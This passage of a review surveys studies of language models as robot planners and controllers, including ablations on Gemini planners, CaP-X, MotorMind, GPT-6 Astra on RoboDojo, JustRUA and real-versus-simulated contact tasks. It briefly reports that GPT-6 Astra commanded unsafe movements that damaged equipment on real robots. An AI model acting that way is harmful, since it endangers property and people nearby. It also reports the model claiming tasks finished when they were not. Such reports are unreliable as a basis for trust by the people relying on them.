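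The real-world trials were few because a real robot can make only one attempt at a time, and Berman and colleagues present them as illustrations, not measurements. The results broadly match those from simulated navigation. There were no real-world trials with an arm, so the evidence for the supervision penalty, the gain on new tasks and the cursor's effect comes entirely from simulation.

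## Studies that change one part of the system at a time

Anthropic's supervision tests and Harness VLA differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. A more reliable method is to change one part of a single system and run the same tasks again. A Google DeepMind team did this on a large scale in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, published in June 2026.

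### One loop with interchangeable parts

Hu and colleagues began with a description that fits most two-level robot systems. It comes from the options framework in reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses a course of action and follows it until some stopping condition holds. For a robot, the course of action is a subtask command, and the low-level policy is called the controller. A switching rule determines when control returns to the planner, and a memory determines which earlier views and commands the planner receives. One more part prepares the view of the scene, for example by adding a written description to the camera image. Together these parts act as a single policy:

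p(*movement* | *history*, *goal*) = Σ p(*movement* | *current images*, *command*) × p(*command* | *remembered views*, *goal*)

The sum is over all possible commands, but in practice the planner picks one command and the controller follows it until the switching rule ends it. Hi Robot's switching rule is its one-second timer, and MemER adds a memory to a similar loop.

The team set a standard version of each part. The planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash with "thinking" on, so it reasoned before answering. The controller was a Google VLA with 3 billion parameters, and control returned to the planner every 8 seconds. The planner received the image, its last three steps and a written description of the scene, which drew on the simulator's record of which objects were touching.

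They then changed one part at a time on a simulated two-armed robot. Short tasks needed one action, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Long tasks chained several actions together. Reasoning tasks named the object indirectly, as in "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each type had five tasks with 200 attempts each, so differences of more than about 5 points are unlikely to be chance. Success rates were as follows, in percent:

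| Part changed | Setting | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard system | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Planner | Flash, no thinking | 72.6 | 47.0 | 71.8 |
| | Flash-Lite (smaller), no thinking | 70.5 | 48.7 | 58.5 |
| | Flash-Lite, thinking | 74.4 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| | Pro (larger), thinking | 70.1 | 53.1 | 74.4 |
| Controller | 1 billion parameters | 63.4 | 41.3 | 66.9 |
| | The same, trained further in the simulator | 54.6 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
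| Switching rule | Planner's own time estimate | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |
| | Success detector | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |
| View of the scene | Image only | 67.6 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| | Image and plain description | 67.9 | 35.7 | 62.8 |
| | Image and description based on objects' outlines | 73.9 | 47.9 | 68.5 |
| Memory | Summary of ten earlier attempts added | 79.5 | 60.0 | 80.3 |

### What a stronger planner gained

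Using a larger planner barely improved performance. With thinking on, Pro beat Flash by less than 2 points on long and reasoning tasks and did worse on short ones. Flash-Lite, the smallest model, had the best score on long tasks. Turning on thinking helped more, especially for Flash-Lite, which gained 9 points on long tasks and 17 on reasoning tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that small models may already have the knowledge these tasks need, and that larger models may matter more for unfamiliar objects such as a new coffee machine.

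The design may also have hidden some of the larger models' advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the scene descriptions, which included exact contact information from the simulator. Every planner therefore received the same help with physical visual understanding, the skill that had separated good planners from bad ones in earlier tests. The result shows that planner size adds little when another model supplies much of the visual information. The comparison did not test whether a larger planner would do better from the camera image alone.

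On long tasks, the standard description of the scene raised success by nearly 14 points over the image alone. A plain description without contact information or outlines was no better than the image, so the gain came from those details rather than from the use of words. As with the cursor in Anthropic's arm tests, precise information about objects helped much more than another version of the same picture.

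Changing the controller had the largest effect. Training the smaller VLA further on demonstrations from the test simulator cut success on long tasks from 41.3% to 7.5%, although such training would normally help a VLA working alone. Hu and colleagues think the VLA became worse at following varied wording, the weakness that Watts and Cui measured.

The success detector beat the fixed timer by 5 points on long tasks and 8 on reasoning tasks, but it too had access to the simulator's state. When the team randomly corrupted its judgements, an error rate of 10% did not reduce success. Higher rates of false "done" signals reduced it sharply, probably because the planner moved on before the step was finished. Missed successes had less effect, since the next check usually caught them. A real detector may repeat the same mistake at every check, so this result is probably optimistic. For systems with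 only a timer, Hu and colleagues recommend 4 to 8 seconds between planner calls.

Lengthening the memory from one step to the whole attempt made little difference, but the published figures for long tasks conflict. The standard three-step memory scores 58.2% in the memory comparison and 52.4% in the others. If the lower figure is right, a one-step memory did 7 points better. Either way, these tasks need little memory, because the planner can see what has already moved on the table. The summary of earlier attempts was more useful. After ten attempts at the same task, a model wrote short notes on what the controller could and couldn't do. A planner with those notes is no longer zero-shot, although its weights are unchanged.

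The system that combined the best settings scored 67.1% on long tasks, compared with 40.6% for a simple two-level system and 25.3% for the VLA alone. The simple system had no thinking or memory and used a plain image and a timer, so the 26-point gap has several causes. On a real robot, the improved system used only information that cameras could supply. It put 12 of 15 fruits on plates of the matching colour, compared with 9 for the simple system and 3 for the VLA alone.

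The planner's share of the failures is easier to see when the controller almost never fails. Hu and colleagues wrote a scripted controller that used the simulator's exact state and nearly always carried out a command it could parse. With this controller, the full planning system succeeded about 95% of the time on difficult long tasks. Removing parts of that system, such as the scene description or the memory, could lower success to nearly zero. Some of this loss may come from wording, because the controller did nothing when it failed to recognise the verbs and nouns in a command. They did not swap planners in this setting, which would have been the most sensitive way to compare models.

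The study repeated the size comparison with different components, using Qwen planners, π0.5 as the controller and tasks adapted from LIBERO. Planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded in 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% of attempts, differences within the margin of error. Training π0.5 on a single instruction lowered success from 73.3% to 32.0%.

### How often to replan

Hu and colleagues varied the time between planner calls. An earlier study, *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025), instead varied the number of actions between calls. It also replaced the VLA with a motion planner, a conventional program that computes a collision-free path for the arm. The study borrowed the ideas of a control horizon and warm-starting from control engineering. The control horizon is the number of planned actions the robot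 executes before the model replans. Warm-starting means giving the model its previous plan when it replans, with a note of which actions worked.

The robot had to move objects into a basket or onto a plate in an order that obeyed several rules, such as "The orange and lemon cannot be placed consecutively." The prompt listed the objects' locations, so the models did not have to find them in the image. They had to work out a legal order and choose coordinates where each object would fit. The team ran three models on four sets of tasks, with 50 random starting layouts each, and left out trials in which the motion planner malfunctioned.

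The published task completion rates, averaged here over the four sets of tasks, show how the loop and the model interact:

| When the model plans | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 26% | 29% | 21% |
| Again only after a failed action | 36% | 49% | 36% |
| Again halfway through | 42% | 72% | 35% |
| Again every two actions | 51% | 84% | 32% |
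| Every two actions, without the previous plan | 48% | 44% | 3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter horizon is not clearly better. Replanning every two actions gave the best completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, but only two of those differences were statistically significant. However, with 50 trials per combination, the tests could detect only large differences, and the same setting would be very unlikely to come out best in 10 of 12 combinations if the horizon made no difference. The averages suggest that frequent replanning helped Gemini a great deal and GPT-4.1 mini somewhat.

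Replanning could make Llama perform worse. On the simplest set, which used coloured boxes, Llama completed 71% of attempts with a single plan and 31% when it replanned every two actions. Each new plan can correct mistakes but can also introduce them, and a weaker model may introduce more than it corrects.

Reusing the previous plan had a clearer benefit. It raised completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28 points on average, and 13 of those gains were significant. Without the old plan, the model has to solve the whole problem again at each step, and one bad plan can ruin the attempt. Models with the old plan introduced fewer rule violations but were less likely to fix existing ones. The design does not show how much of the gain came from the plan itself, because the same prompt also reported which actions had failed.

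This study isolates planning better than most, because the motion planner stayed fixed and the models were given the objects' locations. It also scored placement separately from rule-following. On one set, GPT-4.1 mini replanning every two actions got all the objects to the right places in 92% of attempts but completed only 18%, since it usually broke a rule about the order. That failure comes from planning, not perception or grasping. The table also shows that replanning widened the gap between models. The three models were within 8 points of one another with one plan each, but 52 points separated the best from the worst when they replanned every two actions. A test that allows only one plan may therefore understate how much better one planner is than another.

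### Giving the planner simpler or harder tools

A planner that writes code depends on the functions it can call. Earlier systems often supplied functions such as "stack these objects in order", in which a programmer had already solved most of the problem. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how much such functions contribute. They gave 12 models from 2025 or earlier the same seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 attempts per condition. The conditions changed the functions, the information about the scene, and whether the model could revise its program:

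| Condition | Attempts to write code | Functions | Information about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator |
| S2 | One | High-level | Cameras and perception software |
| S3 | One | Low-level, with usage examples | As S2 |
| S4 | One | Low-level, no examples | As S2 |
| M1 | Several | High-level | As S2, plus printed output and error messages |
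| M2 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus new camera images |
| M3 | Several | High-level | As M1, plus a written account of what changed |
| M4 | Several | Low-level, with usage examples | As M3 |

With high-level functions, a program can get a grasp position for a cube by naming it. With low-level functions, the model has to find the cube's pixels, convert them to points in space, plan a grasp, compute the joint angles and move the arm. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, this takes dozens of lines of code instead of a single call.

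Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. The difference between S1 and S2 comes from perception errors, because nothing else changes. The difference between S2 and S3 comes mainly from having to assemble the low-level functions, and programs that would not run account for only part of it. A high score with high-level functions may therefore be due in large part to the person who wrote them. Usage examples helped almost every model.

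Seven of the study's authors wrote programs with the same functions and averaged 88.5%, so the functions were good enough for most of the work. With one attempt at S4, the best model averaged a little over 30%. The gap reflects more than planning ability, because the people spent from a few hours to three weeks testing and correcting their programs, while each model wrote its program once.

In CaP-X, printed output and error messages improved most models when they could revise their code. Adding raw camera images made them perform worse than with text alone, and Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely learn to combine code with images of a robot at work. Replacing the images with a written account of what had changed gave the best results. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that account, though, so every other model was also getting help from a second model with stronger vision. Hu and colleagues found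 that a plain description did not help their planner, perhaps because it covered only the current scene. The account in CaP-X also covered what had changed and whether the task was finished.

With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did as well with low-level functions as with high-level ones. The team built on that in CaP-Agent0, which adds a library of functions taken from earlier successful programs and merges nine candidate programs into one at each turn. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, but it could check its work during the attempt, while the human programs ran once from start to finish.

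CaP-Agent0 did much worse on LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues' altered version of LIBERO. It averaged about 20% when objects had swapped places and 16% when the instruction named a new goal, compared with about 25% and 1% for π0.5. Many of its failures came from the tools, so a low score on these tasks is weak evidence about the planner. The segmentation software often marked the tomato sauce when it was supposed to mark the alphabet soup, and the arm knocked over other objects because nothing checked its path for collisions. *MobiAgent* (2026) likewise found that the CaP-X agent reached objects reliably on a mobile robot but had trouble grasping them.

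One experiment in CaP-X changed only the planner and kept the same functions and robot. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a small coding model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on three of the tasks. The model's success at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation, and from 12% to 76% on a real arm, compared with 84% for human code. Before training, the model often skipped the grasp and moved an empty gripper to where the cube should go. The whole gain came from better programs, although the model was no longer zero-shot on these tasks.

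### A stronger model in the same scaffold

The planner can also choose the robot's movements. In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), one unmodified VLM does nearly all the reasoning, with no VLA, generated code or separate segmentation model. The VLM fills five roles, each with its own prompt. As planner, it splits the task into subgoals, each with a test for success. As executor, it proposes a few movements, such as "move left 40 mm" or "close the gripper", which ordinary control software carries out. As monitor, it checks new images while the arm moves and can cancel the remaining movements. As verifier, it judges whether the subgoal is complete, and as memory, it keeps notes for later steps.

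*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared interfaces for a single frontier model and found that commands for the gripper's position worked better than commands for the joint angles. In MotorMind, the VLM draws boxes around the target in two camera views and the harness computes the target's position from them, so the VLM does not have to estimate distances itself.

With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a fast general model, MotorMind succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on the original LIBERO-PRO tasks and 53.8% on the altered ones. When Li and colleagues ran the CaP-X agent with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, it reached at most 13.3% and 19.2%. MotorMind's harness evidently made up for its lighter model, at least against CaP-X as they configured it. π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO, scored 98.3% and 63.3% and took about 6 seconds per attempt, compared with nearly 4 minutes for MotorMind.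 On a real arm, MotorMind put a cube, a toy corn cob or a battery into a bowl or box in 95% of 120 attempts, half of them with a person moving things during the attempt.

To test the effect of the model, Li and colleagues replaced Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and left the harness alone. Success rose from 66.7% to 83.3%:

| Task set | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 70% | 80% |
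| Object | 80% | 100% |
| Goal | 50% | 70% |

These are single runs of 30 tasks, so the gain amounts to five more successes. In another of the study's experiments, raising the time limit from 450 to 900 seconds lowered Qwen's success from 66.7% to 50%, also a difference of five tasks. Extra time should rarely make a robot fail, so chance probably explains much of that drop and could also explain the gain from GPT-6 Sol. The improvement in all three sets makes a real gain likely, but its size is uncertain.

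Even a precise figure would not measure planning alone, because the new model took over all five roles at once and the gain could have come from better movements or better checks. Removing one role at a time helps separate their effects a little. Without replanning, success fell to 36.7%, and without the verifier it fell to 60%, a loss of only two tasks. Without the planner the robot never succeeded, but this shows mainly that the harness can't run without it, since the other roles all work on subgoals that the planner writes. *JustRUA* (2026) is a larger controlled study of this kind for GPT-6 agents, on the RoboDojo benchmark.

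### Three sources of failure

Li and colleagues traced most of MotorMind's failures to three weaknesses of the VLM. The most common was poor visual grounding, where the model failed to connect the words of the instruction to the right thing in the image. In one attempt on the real arm, the gripper first went to a white bowl instead of a blue cube, and the monitor caught the mistake in time. The model also declared tasks finished too early, and its poor knowledge of motions led it to keep proposing movements that had no useful effect.

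The team reports that all three decline as VLMs improve. The most direct evidence comes from 240 questions about images from LIBERO demonstrations, 80 for each of three decisions: which movement comes next, whether the last movement helped, and whether the subgoal is complete. GPT-6 Astra did better than Qwen on all of them:

| Decision | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Next movement | 36% | 60% |
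| – moving in a straight line | 23 of 48 | 28 of 48 |
| – rotating the gripper | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| – opening or closing the gripper | 6 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Did the last movement help? | 55% | 76% |
| Is the subgoal complete? | 65% | 83% |

The clearest improvement is in judging completion, where the stronger model made half as many errors. Qwen correctly judged whether a movement had helped 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Knowledge of motions also improved, but mostly for rotations. The gains on straight movements and the gripper are small enough to be due to chance. Even GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong next movement 40% of the time.

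No question tested grounding separately, so the claim that grounding improves is based on the analysis of whole attempts. The LIBERO-Agent results partly support that claim, since recent frontier models rarely picked the wrong target there. Finding an object's exact position is harder, and MotorMind leaves part of that work to the harness.

Better judgement also costs time. GPT-6 Astra took 8.7 seconds per question on average and Qwen 0.28 seconds.

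## GPT-6 Astra and the RoboDojo benchmark

MotorMind's harness calculated each target's position for the model. In September 2026, a team that included some of the makers of the RoboDojo benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with much less help. The model had camera images but no measured distances, no trained policy and no list of skills, and it chose every gripper position itself. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 22.48% over 2,100 simulated attempts, higher than any of the 40 public robot policies. The best of those, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34%.

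Until then, it was unclear whether a general-purpose model could do more than direct a trained policy. Haoxiang You, a PhD student at Yale, told Williams that the model was "not very useful" yet but had "kind of shocked people".

### The benchmark and the harness

RoboDojo has 42 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms, in five groups:

- Generalization (12 tasks), such as folding clothes, with half the attempts in randomized scenes;
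- Precision (8), such as inserting tubes into a rack;
- Long-horizon (8), such as organizing a table;
- Memory (6), such as imitating a sorting sequence;
- Open (8), where the goal comes from language or a picture, such as picking up one named object out of several.

GPT-6 Astra attempted each task 50 times. The success rate is the share of attempts that met every condition, while a progress score from 0 to 100 also gives credit for partial completion. The overall average weights the five task groups equally, so the six Memory tasks together count as much as the twelve Generalization tasks.

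Each attempt began with the instruction and a "task recipe" from the benchmark's wiki. The recipe described the task and its scoring stages but did not give a sequence of actions. At each turn the model received pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the positions of both grippers and the number of control steps left. It kept the text of the whole attempt but only the two latest sets of pictures.

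The model then output a target position in metres, orientation in degrees and opening between 0 and 1 for one or both grippers. Ordinary software checked the target, planned a path for the joints and ran it. The next turn's input included how far the gripper had ended up from the target. The attempt ended after 100 model calls or when the control steps ran out. Only movement used up control steps, so the model could take any amount of time to decide.

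As in Anthropic's tests of direct control, this design puts seeing, planning and much of the movement on one model.

### Where GPT-6 Astra won and lost

GPT-6 Astra led in two of the five groups. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best public policy in each group for comparison.

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
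| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Long-horizon | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Open | 31.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

The standard error of GPT-6 Astra's average is about 0.9 points, so its 3-point lead over DM0.5 is probably not due to chance. But the lead depends on how the benchmark weights its tasks. Without the Open group, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%.

GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage because it received the task recipes and the public policies did not. However, the version of π0.5 released for RoboDojo had trained on the benchmark's own tasks, and the π0.5 entry on the leaderboard reached only 6.9%. The harness alone does not explain the result, because OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts with the same harness.

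The model's success rate varied widely by task. It arranged the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no public policy exceeded 5%, and it solved the equation task in 40%, while the four strongest policies scored zero. However, it never inserted all the tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts, and it built the tower only once in 50 attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 79%.

Making a "kong" in mahjong is the clearest case of GPT-6 Astra planning correctly but failing the task. The robot has to pick the tile that matches the opponent's play, flip it and add it to a row. In a recorded attempt, GPT-6 Astra chose the right tile, but it failed all 50 attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 90%. It also scored zero on tic-tac-toe, although a frontier model can surely work out a move in that game.

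In the failures the team examined, the model often seemed to understand the task but lifted an object to the wrong height, approached at a bad angle or corrected itself too late. It missed a moving object on a conveyor belt, and it knocked over its own tower while reaching for the next block. The team could not tell how much of this came from weak physical knowledge and how much from missing depth information or a command format that allows only one planned motion at a time.

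A small experiment tested how well the model could recover when its view or movements were wrong. The team took eight layouts of a pick-up task that the model had already solved and altered one thing at a time. The model still succeeded in all eight with every picture upside down, in six with left and right mirrored, and in three with a random error averaging 10 cm added to every movement. When the team reversed the signs of the coordinates, it succeeded in four, and in one of those it noted after a wrist picture that its "forward/back estimate was reversed" and changed direction. The tool description showed the altered coordinate limits, which may have been a clue, and eight attempts per condition are too few to rank the conditions. The results do show that the model can sometimes use the result of one movement to correct the next.

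The same team stopped its tests on real robots because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. The team kept records of 33 attempts, and only one, at stacking bowls, fully succeeded. Because the team selected these records around the stoppage, they can't be used to reliably estimate a real-world success rate.

### Demonstrations that lowered success

To try to improve GPT-6 Astra's poor movement, the team gave it one successful demonstration of the same task in a different layout. They did this for 340 combinations of task and layout, covering 34 tasks. One version of the demonstration paired each camera picture with the gripper's position at that moment, in the coordinates the model used for its own commands. The other described the movements in text.

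| Condition | Successes out of 340 | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 78 (22.9%) | – | – |
| Pictures and positions | 61 (17.9%) | 31 | 48 |
| Text | 44 (12.9%) | 18 | 52 |

The drop with text is too lopsided to be chance, but the drop with pictures is weaker evidence because a split of 31 to 48 could be chance. On the 15 tasks that the model had never solved in these layouts, it succeeded in two of 300 attempts with the demonstrations.

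A correct example didn't help GPT-6 Astra with those 15 tasks, which suggests that the model usually had a workable plan but couldn't carry it out precisely enough. If it hadn't known what to do, the example should have helped. The model may also have copied positions that were right only in the other layout. The team tested only one demonstration at a time in one prompt format, so several examples, or one from the current scene, might still help.

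### Changing one design choice at a time

The low Precision score led another group to suspect the harness. In November 2026, *JustRUA*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, started from the official RoboDojo harness, changed one thing at a time, and kept each change that helped at a reasonable cost.

Running 2,100 attempts for every design would have been too expensive, so the team chose 111 that covered all 42 tasks and kept the same layouts for every design. They used four layouts for each of the 23 tasks whose scores varied most between layouts, and one for each of the other 19. On this set, the official harness had a progress score of 29.7, close to the 29.0 from its full evaluation.

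The team estimated the standard deviation of a single overall score at 2.6 points and ran each design only once. Gaps of three or four points in this table could therefore be due to chance.

| Change | Score before | Score after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every picture from the attempt | 29.7 | 34.7 | Yes |
| Stop each motion after 20 control steps | 34.7 | 38.0 | Yes |
| Offer named skills | 38.0 | 34.6 | No |
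| Show a demonstration in pictures | 38.0 | 39.9 | No |
| Give a demonstration as text | 38.0 | 35.2 | No |
| Add a library of skills written by an AI agent | 38.0 | 37.0 | No |
| Report the gripper's actual opening and forces | 38.0 | 39.8 | Yes |
| Add depth predicted from the pictures | 39.8 | 42.4 | Yes |
| Add exact depth from the simulator | 39.8 | 46.0 | No, for reference only |
| Add a panel of suggested grasps | 42.4 | 42.1 | No |
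| Allow code and remove the limit on decisions | 42.4 | 50.3 | Yes |

The first two changes kept every picture in the model's context and stopped execution after 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds. The model could then use what it had seen before an arm blocked the view. When the planning software produced a wild motion, stopping early limited the damage because the model soon got a new look at the scene. Together, the changes raised the Precision group's score from 12.7 to 25.0, about level with DM0.5's 24.8 on the full benchmark. The smaller set has few Precision attempts, and the group's score varied a lot between designs, but some of GPT-6 Astra's apparent weakness at precise work probably came from the official harness.

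The team offered the model named skills such as "pick", "transport" and "handover", all built from the same basic gripper command. The model used them in most of its calls. It also moved its cameras to get a better view 211 times in 42 attempts, up from 59, and dropped more of the objects it held. The score did not rise. Unlike SayCan's skills, these contained no trained movement or new control software, so they gave the model shorter commands for movements it could already order.

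**Experience.** Each demonstration came from one successful attempt at the same task by another system. With demonstrations, the model passed objects between arms by way of the table more often and dropped fewer of them. Neither form of demonstration clearly changed the overall score, whereas the score dropped in the earlier experiment. The kong task shows why better plans may not raise scores. One arm can't both flip the tile far enough and place it, and without help GPT-6 Astra never planned to use both arms. With a demonstration, it flipped the tile with one arm, set it down and picked it up with the other, but then knocked over the row while pushing the tile into place and scored zero.

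The AI agent that wrote the skill library reviewed the model's attempts and revised the skills over five rounds. Empty grasps fell from 47 to 33 in 42 attempts, but the overall score stayed level. Each task had only one practice attempt, so the experiment can't rule out gains from much longer practice. Using experience from the test tasks also makes a score hard to compare with a zero-shot score, and the team left all of that experience out of the final system.

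**Scene geometry.** Pictures with predicted depth cut empty grasps from 41 to 16 and failures at fine placement from 18 to 7. The depth software used only the ordinary camera pictures, and its distances were wrong by tens of centimetres. It did correctly show which things were nearer and which were farther away, and the team thinks that was enough to help. The number of dropped objects hardly changed (31 and 28), which suggests that depth helped the gripper reach the right place more than it helped it keep hold.

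The gripper readings fixed a simpler problem. After the model closed the gripper on a tube, the official harness reported the commanded opening, 0.24, although the tube had stopped the fingers at 0.44. With the actual opening and the force on each finger, the model could detect that the gripper was holding something.

Grasps suggested by a separate trained model did not help in any of the four formats the team tried. The suggestions either cluttered the images or added extra images at every turn, and GPT-6 Astra needed the suggestions only at the start of a grasp.

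In the last step, the model could write and run programs, and 123 of its 132 code runs calculated geometry. In the tube task, it picked out points along a tube in the head camera's image and used the camera's known position to calculate where those points lay on the table. Its next command was 1.2 mm from the calculated centre line of the tube. It scored 100 on a layout where it had scored 40 with predicted depth alone, and it needed fewer decisions. The model had chosen the correct tube and hole, and the calculation was more precise than its own estimate.

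The 8-point gain may come from the use of code, the removal of the 100-decision limit, or both, since the team made these changes at the same time. An earlier test suggests the limit mattered. Allowing several moves per decision raised the score from 38.0 to 42.0, and most of that gain came from six attempts that had previously run out of decisions. Better coordinates probably account for much of the improvement from code, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

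In a sample of 42 tasks with one attempt at each, even the final system scored below 50 on 21. The most common cause, in eight tasks, was a plan that did not suit the arm, such as pouring forwards when a sideways pour would work. Unplanned collisions and slipping grasps each affected six tasks, and unclear prompts or scoring rules affected five, with some overlap. Planning failures therefore remained, but they now came from plans that reflected what the task required without accounting for what this particular arm could do.

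### Contact, in simulation and on a real robot

*LLM4Robot-Bench* tested whether simulated success carries over to real objects by building each of 16 household tasks twice, once physically and once in a simulator. The simulated version copied measurements of the real table, objects and cameras, down to the weight of a piece of jelly (26.4 g). GPT-6 Astra had three attempts at each task in each version. It received ordinary pictures and the robot's position, with no depth or force readings, and could control the gripper only by setting how wide it opened.

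As the tasks demanded more control of contact, success rates fell similarly in simulation and on the real robot. They were 66.7%, 47.6% and 0% in simulation, and 80%, 47.6% and 0% on the real robot. These are some of the individual tasks.

| Task | Main demand | Simulated successes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | Placement | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Line up a charger with a socket | Alignment | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
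| Hang a hat on a rack | Orientation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Pour marbles into a cup | Controlled motion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lift an orange segment | Gentle grip | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lift a piece of jelly | Gentle grip | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Pull the cap off a marker | Two firm grips | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | Repeated regrasping | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sweep three scattered blocks | Repeated new contacts | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

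Ten of the 16 tasks had identical results in simulation and in the real world, and the other six differed by one success. This is encouraging for the use of simulators, but the model failed every attempt at seven of the ten matching tasks, and three attempts are too few to distinguish a 50% success rate from an 80% one. People judged the real charger's alignment by eye, while the simulator applied a fixed tolerance, which may explain the charger task's one failure in simulation.

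The hat task is the best evidence of a problem in spatial reasoning. The model could find, grasp and lift the hat, but in six attempts it never turned the opening to line up with the rack's branch. In the bottle cap task, the robot could grip the cap, but one turn of the gripper can't unscrew it, and the cap slipped or fell when the model tried to continue.

In a separate trial, the model swept two blocks into a dustpan when they started near its entrance. With three scattered blocks, it had to find a new contact and direction for each stroke as the blocks moved, and it never finished. The team concludes that useful local actions often did not lead to a completed task. However, the harder tasks are also longer and need more spatial reasoning, so contact alone can't explain the falling success rates.

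### Sharing control with a trained policy

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a paper from the robotics company Galbot, compares GPT-6 Astra alone with GPT-6 Astra supervising a trained VLA. If GPT-6 Astra plans well but moves clumsily, the VLA should help most on tasks where contact is difficult.

On ten RoboDojo tasks with five attempts each, the supervised system, which used a version of π0.5 trained on the benchmark, succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 13. Supervision raised the progress score for building a tower from 12 to 64 and for folding clothes from 40 to 100. On classifying objects, where the movements are simpler, GPT-6 Astra did better alone (100 against 71). The team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 did badly, so neither total is comparable with the leaderboard.

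On RoboLab, a benchmark of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks for one arm, GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. When it supervised π0.5, a policy that had not been trained on those tasks, it succeeded in 46, and π0.5 alone succeeded in 18. A trained policy that doesn't fit the task adds little when the model can already do the movements.

The model's weakness in movement was clearest in tests with many-fingered hands. In one, the hand already held a block and had to keep turning it for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra never dropped the block in five attempts, but it kept the block near the required angle only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a controller trained on that task. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go while others hold, and the model mostly kept its grip and barely moved. But the trained controller acted at every control step and received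 different inputs, so the gap is not due to skill alone.

In the supervised trials, GPT-6 Astra made some useful decisions about when to act. In a disk-stacking task, the VLA proposed releasing a disk that was still above the stack. GPT-6 Astra delayed the release, lowered the disk in short steps until it touched, and returned control to the VLA. In another attempt, GPT-6 Astra's corrections moved the disk away from the target, and the robot recovered only after the VLA took over again. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes misjudged the outcome. For example, it reported success when an egg that should have been upright was lying on its side.

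As in Anthropic's tests, a supervisor could make the VLA fail at tasks it could do alone. In simulated kitchens, π0.5 alone placed a coffee mug in three of five attempts and washed lettuce in two of five. GPT-6 Astra failed all five attempts at each task, both with and without π0.5.

Navigation comes closest to a test of seeing and planning without difficult movement, because the simulator carries out each step forward or turn. GPT-6 Astra used one forward camera and no map. It reached the goal in 46 of 50 attempts at following English route instructions, a higher success rate than the specialized navigation models that Galbot ran on the same routes. It did less well at finding an object without a route, succeeding in 28 of 50 attempts in one set of buildings and 41 of 50 in another, and it often took long detours. Even after recognizing a landmark, it sometimes misjudged where it was or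 whether to stop.

### Whether fixed lists of skills had hidden the ability

Since SayCan, many planners had only chosen from a fixed list of skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) places such systems at one end of a range, with models that write whole programs at the other. A fixed list limits what a test can measure, because a model that selects "pick up the cup" cannot show whether it could choose a grasp, notice a miss and adjust the angle.

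The menus of ready-made movements probably hid little of what models before GPT-6 Astra could do, because those models needed the movements. GPT-5.5 had the same freedom as Astra on RoboDojo and almost always failed, and the models in Anthropic's tests did poorly when they controlled an arm directly.

In the simulated kitchens, GPT-6 Astra completed 14 of 25 attempts at combinations of steps that were new to π0.5, while π0.5 alone completed one. A planner that could only send commands to π0.5 would have had trouble doing this. In one of the RoboDojo tests with altered cameras, GPT-6 Astra used its right arm as a movable camera while the left arm grasped a corkscrew. The prompt had suggested using an idle wrist camera, so the idea was not entirely the model's own, but a planner limited to a menu of skills like "pick up" could not have carried it out.

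The RoboDojo team also had the model write, test and revise a program to play the piano with two simulated hands. After 33 tries, the program played "Twinkle, Twinkle" about as accurately as a controller trained by reinforcement learning (0.902 against 0.886 on a score that penalizes both wrong and missed notes). On part of a Chopin nocturne, it reached only 0.599. The model could produce some fast, coordinated movement if it had time to plan the whole motion beforehand.

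JustRUA found no clear benefit from adding named skills, but the model could still issue ordinary gripper commands alongside them. The result therefore does not show how much a model would lose if it had only the named skills.

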